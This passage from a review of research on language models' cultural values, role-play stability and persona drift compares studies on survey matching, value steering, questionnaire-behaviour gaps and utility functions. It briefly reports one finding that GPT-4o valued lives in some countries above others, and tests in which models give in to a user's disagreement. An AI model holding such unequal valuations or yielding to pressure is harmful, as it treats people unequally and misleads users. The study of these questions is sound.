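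Rystrøm and colleagues found that the best predictor of how well a model matched national surveys was how consistent its answers were when a topic was repeated in different words. If two sets of a model's answers barely agree, neither can agree closely with a survey. Part of what looks like cultural bias may therefore be noise. Rigouts Terryn and Bulté found much more consistent answers, with 87 per cent of replies matching the most common one, but they repeated identical prompts.

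The two studies also differ on Dutch. In Rigouts Terryn and Bulté's data, answers to Dutch prompts were slightly closer to Dutch values than to American ones, with correlations of 0.84 and 0.81. The two populations are so similar that the choice of questions could determine which one a model's answers appear closer to.

The language of a prompt might bring out a culture in ways that value surveys miss. Psychologists have found that East Asians pay more attention to the background of a scene than North Americans do, and that Americans prefer more excited forms of happiness. In *Beyond Instrumental and Substitutive Paradigms*, Hu, Peng and colleagues (2026) gave eight tasks based on such findings to a set of American models and a set of Chinese models, each in English and Chinese. Changing the language reproduced the human difference in eight of 18 comparisons. In the others, it made no difference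 or had the opposite effect. For example, when the models described pictures, English prompts produced more background detail than Chinese ones.

The differences between models from the two countries were no closer to the human pattern, matching it in seven comparisons. The study included only one developer from each country, so it can't separate the effect of nationality from other differences between OpenAI's and Baidu's models.

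Hu and colleagues conclude that models have their own "machine culture", a blend of contradictory tendencies that doesn't match any human group. They attribute the uniformly cheerful answers on some of the emotional tasks to human-feedback training. As with the two versions of GPT-3.5, this explanation is a guess, because they didn't test the same models without that training.

*MSQA* (2026) found that newer models can perform well across languages and still have large gaps in cultural knowledge. It tested 21 leading models on 1,064 factual questions written natively in 11 language groups. Knowing facts about a culture is different from expressing its values, but a model that lacks the facts is unlikely to get the values right.

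### Is steering a failure?

Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) reached the most negative conclusion, in *Randomness, Not Representation*. They asked five models to answer 180 survey questions as people from 15 countries, and compared the answers with those of real people. With a prompt from earlier research, the models' answers were on average 6.14 times as far from people's answers as different countries' answers were from each other. With a prompt that they had optimised using human answers to half of the questions, the ratio was 1.94. On this measure, even with the optimised prompt, a survey from another country would on average be a better guide to a country's opinions than a model's answers.

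Some of that distance may be built into the method. If the human figures are national averages, they can fall between two answer options, whereas a model must choose one. This can't account for a ratio of 6, but it matters more for a ratio below 2. The size of the drop between the two prompts is also a reason for caution. If a better prompt removes most of the excess distance, the experiment shows that steering is unreliable but not how well it could work. Khan and colleagues say that steering may succeed in specific circumstances.

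Their result is compatible with Rigouts Terryn and Bulté's. A model's answers can correctly show Egyptians as more religious than the Dutch while being far from the answers that either population gives. That may be enough for someone who wants a rough contrast between two countries, but not for a company that wants to replace a survey of Egyptians with a model, or for a developer who promises users in Cairo a model that shares their values.

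### One set of values or many

The results bear on whether a model should have one set of values or express different values on request. Kovač and colleagues say this depends on the application and on the people it affects. Some applications need a model with fixed values, and others need a highly controllable one. For example, a counselling service for teenagers shouldn't take on the values of whoever writes to it, but a simulated focus group is useless if all its members have the same values. They also mention a compromise that Rebecca Johnson and colleagues proposed in 2022, in which a model would adhere to basic human rights but be able to deal with conflicting value systems beyond them.

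Kovač et al. (2023) contrast ROOTS, a collection of training text in 47 natural languages, with Constitutional AI, Anthropic's method of training a model to follow an explicit list of principles. They see ROOTS as an attempt to make cultural perspectives more controllable and Constitutional AI as an attempt to make them less controllable, especially perspectives that conflict with the principles.

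The paper's experiments don't test this contrast, because none of the models compared came from Anthropic and none was trained to represent many cultures. The evidence on ROOTS's side is also discouraging. Text in many languages may give a model the material for many perspectives, but the studies of language show that a prompt in Arabic or Dutch doesn't reliably bring out the matching perspective. Upstage's version of LLaMA was much more controllable than LLaMA itself, which suggests that controllability depends heavily on later training in following instructions.

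Kovač's group also raise the possibility that a model might "hallucinate" a cultural perspective that no one in its training data holds. If so, checking the diversity of the training text wouldn't be enough, and developers would have to test what the model expresses.

Better steering wouldn't fully solve the problem of adapting to a user's culture. People in the same country disagree, so a model that gave every Egyptian the average Egyptian's view of premarital sex would be wrong about many of them. It would also have to guess who is Egyptian, since Arabic is spoken in many countries and by emigrants elsewhere. Rystrøm and colleagues avoid part of this problem by asking whether a model reproduces the spread of opinion in a population. This approach is better suited to a model that describes a society than to one that advises a member of it.

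The controllability score can't settle the choice either. A score near zero could come from a model with firm values that refused to play anyone else, or from one that could barely do the task, as Ada's did. A high score is ambiguous too, because a model may treat "You are a person who values power" as a request for fiction. A developer could reasonably want a model that plays Sauron convincingly on a questionnaire and still gives the same advice about a user's sick mother. To test for both, an experimenter would have to give the model the role and then check its advice.

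## Later tests on more models, longer conversations and behaviour

*Stick to your Role!* (Kovač, Portelas and colleagues, 2024), the Inria group's follow-up study, gave models roles and then tested their questionnaire answers and their choices in practical situations. It compared 21 models from six families, including GPT-3.5, Meta's LLaMA 2 and Mistral's open model Mixtral.

### Simulated people in place of shuffled answers

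The follow-up replaced the 2023 paper's shuffled questionnaires with characters. Each model played 60 figures from Tolkien's books and 50 real people, including Mother Teresa and Joseph Stalin. A model that plays its roles consistently should score higher on benevolence as Mother Teresa than as Stalin, whatever the preceding conversation was about.

Before each questionnaire item, the character exchanged a few messages with a second copy of the same model, which played a human user. The user opened with one of the five topics used in 2023, such as chess or a joke. Kovač and colleagues ranked the characters on each value after each topic and calculated how well the rankings agreed. Because they ranked characters instead of shuffles, rank-order stability means much the same here as it does in studies of people.

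Mixtral scored highest, with 0.43 for the Tolkien characters and 0.50 for the real people. Both scores are below those in the human studies, which were 0.57 for children and 0.66 for young adults. The better of two GPT-3.5 versions scored 0.20 with the Tolkien characters. The models arguably had the easier test, since characters such as Gandalf and Sauron differ more from each other than most pairs of young adults do.

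Models without a role were much more stable. Ipsative stability, which compares a model's own rankings of the values, was 0.84 for Mixtral, 0.73 for the largest Qwen model and 0.62 for Zephyr 7B. It was 0.59 for the young adults and 0.66 for the children. Zephyr had scored only 0.13 when the 2023 paper compared file formats, which is consistent with the suspicion that code affects answers to the questionnaire more than conversation does.

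### How roles fade in long conversations

The first experiments used conversations of only three generated messages. When Kovač and colleagues lengthened the conversations to 43 messages, Mixtral's rank-order stability with the Tolkien characters fell from 0.42 to about 0.16, but its ipsative stability stayed high.

Both results would make sense if the characters were becoming alike. Suppose that after a long conversation both Gandalf and Sauron put benevolence first and power last. Each character's priorities are the same after chess as after a joke, so ipsative stability is high. But their scores are so close that small differences between conversations can change which of them scores as more benevolent, so rank-order stability is low. If each character had kept a distinct profile, both measures would have stayed high.

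Kovač and colleagues checked this by giving Mixtral the questionnaire with no role and no conversation, which produced a neutral profile. As the conversations grew longer, the characters' profiles moved closer to the neutral one, so Mixtral drifted toward a default perspective even when it had been assigned a character.

More recent studies suggest that questionnaires can miss this kind of fading. *Stable Personas* (2026) followed simulated people through 18-turn conversations and compared their self-reports with observers' ratings of how strongly they expressed their assigned traits. For the most intense personas, the self-reports barely changed between turns 6 and 18, while the observers' ratings fell by 2.7 to 4 points, depending on how the prompt described the persona.

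A model can also portray a role wrongly from the start. *The Failure Happens Before the Drift* (2026) gave simulated people profiles drawn from the World Values Survey and let them talk to one another. By the stricter of two criteria, only 1.9 per cent of GPT-4o's personas drifted. But the models had difficulty preserving moderate profiles, and many personas that began near the middle of the scale between survival and self-expression ended up at the survival end.

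### The public leaderboard

The Inria group also turned the method into a public ranking, the *Stick To Your Role! Leaderboard* (Kovač, Perez and colleagues, 2024). It uses 50 new characters and gives each one a different topic. Most conversations start from Reddit posts, some thousands of words long. In other rounds, the characters discuss chess or grammar with another character, or answer without any conversation. Each model answers about 16,000 PVQ questions.

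The table shows selected results. The second column gives the comparative fit index, which measures how well the answers match the structure Schwartz's theory predicts. For example, questions about the same value should receive similar answers. Psychologists usually want an index of at least 0.90.

| Model | Rank-order stability | Comparative fit index |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | **0.813** | **0.845** |
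| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.810 | 0.707 |
| QwQ-32B | 0.809 | 0.693 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.679 | 0.719 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.497 | 0.698 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 0.281 | 0.467 |
| phi-4 | 0.099 | 0.427 |

The leaderboard's newest entries, including Qwen3 and Llama 4 Scout, date from April 2025. Several newer models scored above the human figure of 0.66, so the 2024 finding that every model was less stable than people no longer holds. They did so even though the leaderboard's test is probably harder than the original study's, since Mixtral scored lower on it. However, the comparison is still between models' stability when the topic changes and people's stability over years. Newer models aren't always more stable than older ones, as Llama 4 Scout scored well below Llama 3.3.

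No model on the *Stick To Your Role! Leaderboard* reached a fit of 0.90. Microsoft's phi-4 had a fit of 0.828 without a conversation, 0.750 after the shortest Reddit posts and 0.145 after the longest. These figures are rough because fifty characters are few for this kind of analysis. But such a large drop suggests that after a long text the questionnaire no longer properly measured the values phi-4 expressed, which is a different problem from the characters adopting new values.

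In *Personality Without Persons?*, Zierahn, Cachero and colleagues (2026) question whether human personality inventories apply to models at all. They note that models' scores on these inventories already inform claims about AI governance.

### Whether answers predict behaviour

*Stick to your Role!* used three tasks to test whether the characters also behaved consistently. In the first, a Tolkien character with ten silver coins met a beggar and decided how many to give. In the second, the character found a lost bag of gold with the owner's name on it and could keep or return it. In the third, a real person such as Einstein planned a schedule and chose how much time to spend on religious practices.

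The highest rank-order stability was 0.31 for donations, 0.16 for the lost gold and 0.68 for religion. The models with the most stable questionnaire answers were generally also among the most stable on donations and religion, but they hardly differed from the rest on the lost gold.

In the steadier models, characters who scored higher on benevolence and universalism gave more to beggars, and those who scored higher on power and achievement gave less. These links were weak, and even for Mixtral the correlation between benevolence and donations was below 0.3.

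Noise may explain much of that weak correlation, because two unreliable measures can't correlate strongly even if the things they measure are closely related. If Mixtral's stability scores of 0.43 and 0.31 represent the reliability of the questionnaire and the donation task, the highest expected correlation is √(0.43 × 0.31), or about 0.37. This ceiling is rough because Kovač and colleagues compared answers and donations given after the same conversation topic, which may have pushed both in the same direction.

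The tasks were also multiple-choice questions, and a model loses nothing by picking "8 coins" from a list. *Revisiting LLM Value Probing Strategies* (Shen, Singh et al., 2025) has a similar limitation, because the models rated someone else's decisions rather than making their own. The study compared models' answers to World Values Survey questions with their ratings of what a person might do in everyday situations, such as taking in elderly parents or finding them a care home. Most of the correlations were between 0.1 and 0.3.

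*The Personality Illusion* (Han, Kocielnik and colleagues, 2025) compared 12 models' questionnaire answers with their results on tasks closer to behaviour. The questionnaires covered the Big Five and self-control. The tasks were a card game that measures risk-taking, a word-association test for social bias, factual questions that measure overconfidence, and moral dilemmas in which a user disagreed with the model's first answer. Only about 24 per cent of the links between traits and tasks were statistically significant. Of those, 52 per cent went in the direction psychologists expect in people, compared with the 50 per cent expected by chance.

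Larger models did somewhat better. The links went in the expected direction 64 per cent of the time for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 68 per cent for GPT-4o and 82 per cent for Qwen3-235B, though only Qwen3-235B's result was clearly better than chance.

The design makes it hard to find a link between self-description and behaviour within a single model. The runs of each model differed only in the random seed, the amount of randomness in its answers and which of three default instructions it received. If a model describes itself in nearly the same way every time, there is little variation to compare with its behaviour. Studies of people compare individuals who differ much more.

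A second experiment avoids this problem by deliberately creating large differences. When Han and colleagues told models to be agreeable, the models rated themselves as much more agreeable, but their tendency to give in to a user's opinion changed little and inconsistently. Telling models to be self-controlled also changed their self-descriptions, but did not reliably change how many risks they took. These results are stronger evidence of a gap between answers and behaviour than the weak correlations are. A high score for perspective controllability may therefore show only that a model can describe the person it was told to be.

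### Coherent preferences and unstable answers

The most direct challenge to the 2023 paper's picture comes from Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*. They gave 23 models pairs drawn from 500 outcomes, such as receiving a kayak or global poverty falling by 10 per cent, and asked which they preferred. They then looked for a utility function, a set of numbers that would explain the choices. In their version, each outcome has an average utility μ and a variance σ², and the probability that a model prefers x to y is:

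P(x over y) = Φ((μx − μy) / √(σx² + σy²))

Φ converts the result into a probability. If two outcomes have the same average utility, the model should choose each half the time. The further apart their average utilities are, the more predictable its choice should be.

A model that answered at random would show cyclic preferences (A over B, B over C and C over A) in about a quarter of all sets of three outcomes. The largest models did so in less than 1 per cent. When these models answered open-ended questions, they chose the outcome with the highest utility more than 60 per cent of the time.

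Mazeika and colleagues also put the questions to GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini after long, unrelated software engineering logs, and the models' utilities hardly changed. This need not conflict with the 2023 finding about C++, because there the question was itself part of the code, whereas here the models read the logs first and then answered an ordinary question. The result is stronger evidence against the idea that any unrelated text will shift a model's values than against the 2023 finding.

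Khan and colleagues showed that the form of the question still matters. *Utility Engineering* had reported that GPT-4o valued lives in some countries far more than lives in others. When Khan's group used a scale with a neutral option, scores for different countries became more uniform, and when they removed that option, a hierarchy appeared. Forcing a choice may create a preference, or it may reveal a weak one that a neutral answer would conceal. Either way, a preference that appears only when a model can't answer neutrally is poor evidence of how it would act when it can treat people equally.

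In *Persistent Instability in LLM's Personality Measurements*, Tosato, Helbling and colleagues (2025) collected more than two million answers to personality questionnaires from 25 open models. They shuffled the questions 250 times and also reworded them. Larger models answered more consistently, but even those with more than 400 billion parameters had standard deviations above 0.3 on a five-point scale. Letting models reason before answering usually increased the variation. Rewriting the questions to suit a language model did not significantly change the variation. Tosato's group cite the 2023 paper's view that one model contains many perspectives as a likely explanation.

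A standard deviation of 0.3 is fairly small, equal to that of a model that answers 4 nine times out of ten and 5 the tenth time. The study didn't ask people the same questions in 250 different orders, so it can't show whether their answers would vary less.

*Utility Engineering* and *Persistent Instability* can both be right because they measure different things. Mazeika's group combined a model's answers across different presentations of the same question before looking for a consistent order, which averages out much of the variation that Tosato and colleagues measured. Many of the 500 outcomes also differ greatly in value, so a model can consistently prefer saving a child to receiving a kayak and still waver between 4 and 5 when asked to rate whether it is talkative.

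The largest recent study, *Do LLMs Have Values?* (Zhang, Chen et al., 2026), has a similar limitation. It put 150,000 queries to each of 106 models, across 625 scenarios, and compared the results with survey answers from about 95,000 people. The models clustered at the edge of the range of human values, and 11 of 21 representative models gave less varied answers than the population of any country. Zhang and colleagues conclude that models have values of their own.

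The clustering is good evidence that models have similar average profiles. The comparison with countries doesn't show that a model is as consistent as an individual, because one person's answers would also vary less than a whole population's. Newer models weren't necessarily more uniform. The dispersion score was 0.480 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 0.453 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, both released in 2026, against 0.080 for the older GPT-4.1.

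Recordings of models' internal activity help explain why there is evidence for both sides. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) recorded this activity in three open models while they played 275 roles. The roles differed mainly in how closely they resembled the models' usual helpful assistant. The researchers then measured this resemblance during simulated conversations of up to 15 turns, 100 for each kind of subject.

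The models stayed close to the assistant when they helped with coding or writing, but moved away from it when users discussed emotional problems or pressed them about their own nature. Lu's group conclude that training only "loosely tethers" models to the assistant. The results support both the idea of a stable default in ordinary work and the 2023 paper's warning that context can move a model away from it. But the study measured how much a model resembled an assistant, not how it prioritised Schwartz's values, and one could change without the other.

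### Asking the same questions in many contexts

Kovač and colleagues propose that developers report stability as a property of a model, alongside its size and knowledge. They would measure it by asking the same questions in many contexts, whereas most tests ask many questions in one context. Their own test took 10,000 queries for a model without a role (5 topics × 50 orders of the answers × 40 questions). With the Tolkien characters it took 60,000, because they repeated the test for 60 characters and five random seeds. For comparison, MMLU, a widely used test of general knowledge, has 14,000 questions. By their count, testing longer conversations takes 300,000 queries, and they ran that test with the characters only on Mixtral.

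These numbers are manageable for a company that develops models, especially as all 40 questions can follow the same conversation. Choosing the contexts is harder. The five original topics don't include emotional support or discussions of the model's own nature, which caused the most drift in the experiments by Lu and colleagues. They also leave out agent systems, in which software lets models plan and carry out tasks. *PTCBENCH* (2026) described different locations to models and then tested their personality. The agent system AutoGen's conscientiousness score fell by nearly 20 points in several locations, while the underlying models changed less.

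An average can also hide a serious failure. Suppose a model's rankings of its values correlate at 0.9 between any two of four contexts, but at only 0.1 between each of those and a fifth. The average over all ten pairs is 0.58. A model with a correlation of 0.58 between every pair would get the same score, even though it is mediocre everywhere and the first model is unreliable in only one context. If that context is a conversation with someone in distress, a developer needs to know about it. Reporting the lowest correlation as well as the average would distinguish the two models.

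Lu and colleagues found that how close a model stayed to its assistant persona depended mostly on the user's latest message, and that short, well-defined tasks kept it close. A multiple-choice question is such a task, so ending every conversation with a questionnaire may bring a model back to its default just before its drift is measured, even if the contexts are well chosen. Evaluators could avoid this by also rating what the model writes during the conversation, as the observers did in *Stable Personas*.

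Stable answers also need to be checked for accuracy. In *Simulating Eating Disorder Patients with LLMs* (2026), models played patients from published cases and completed a standard symptom questionnaire. Thirty per cent of the combinations of question and condition produced the same score in all 50 runs, but the simulated patients tended to report more severe symptoms than the real ones had.
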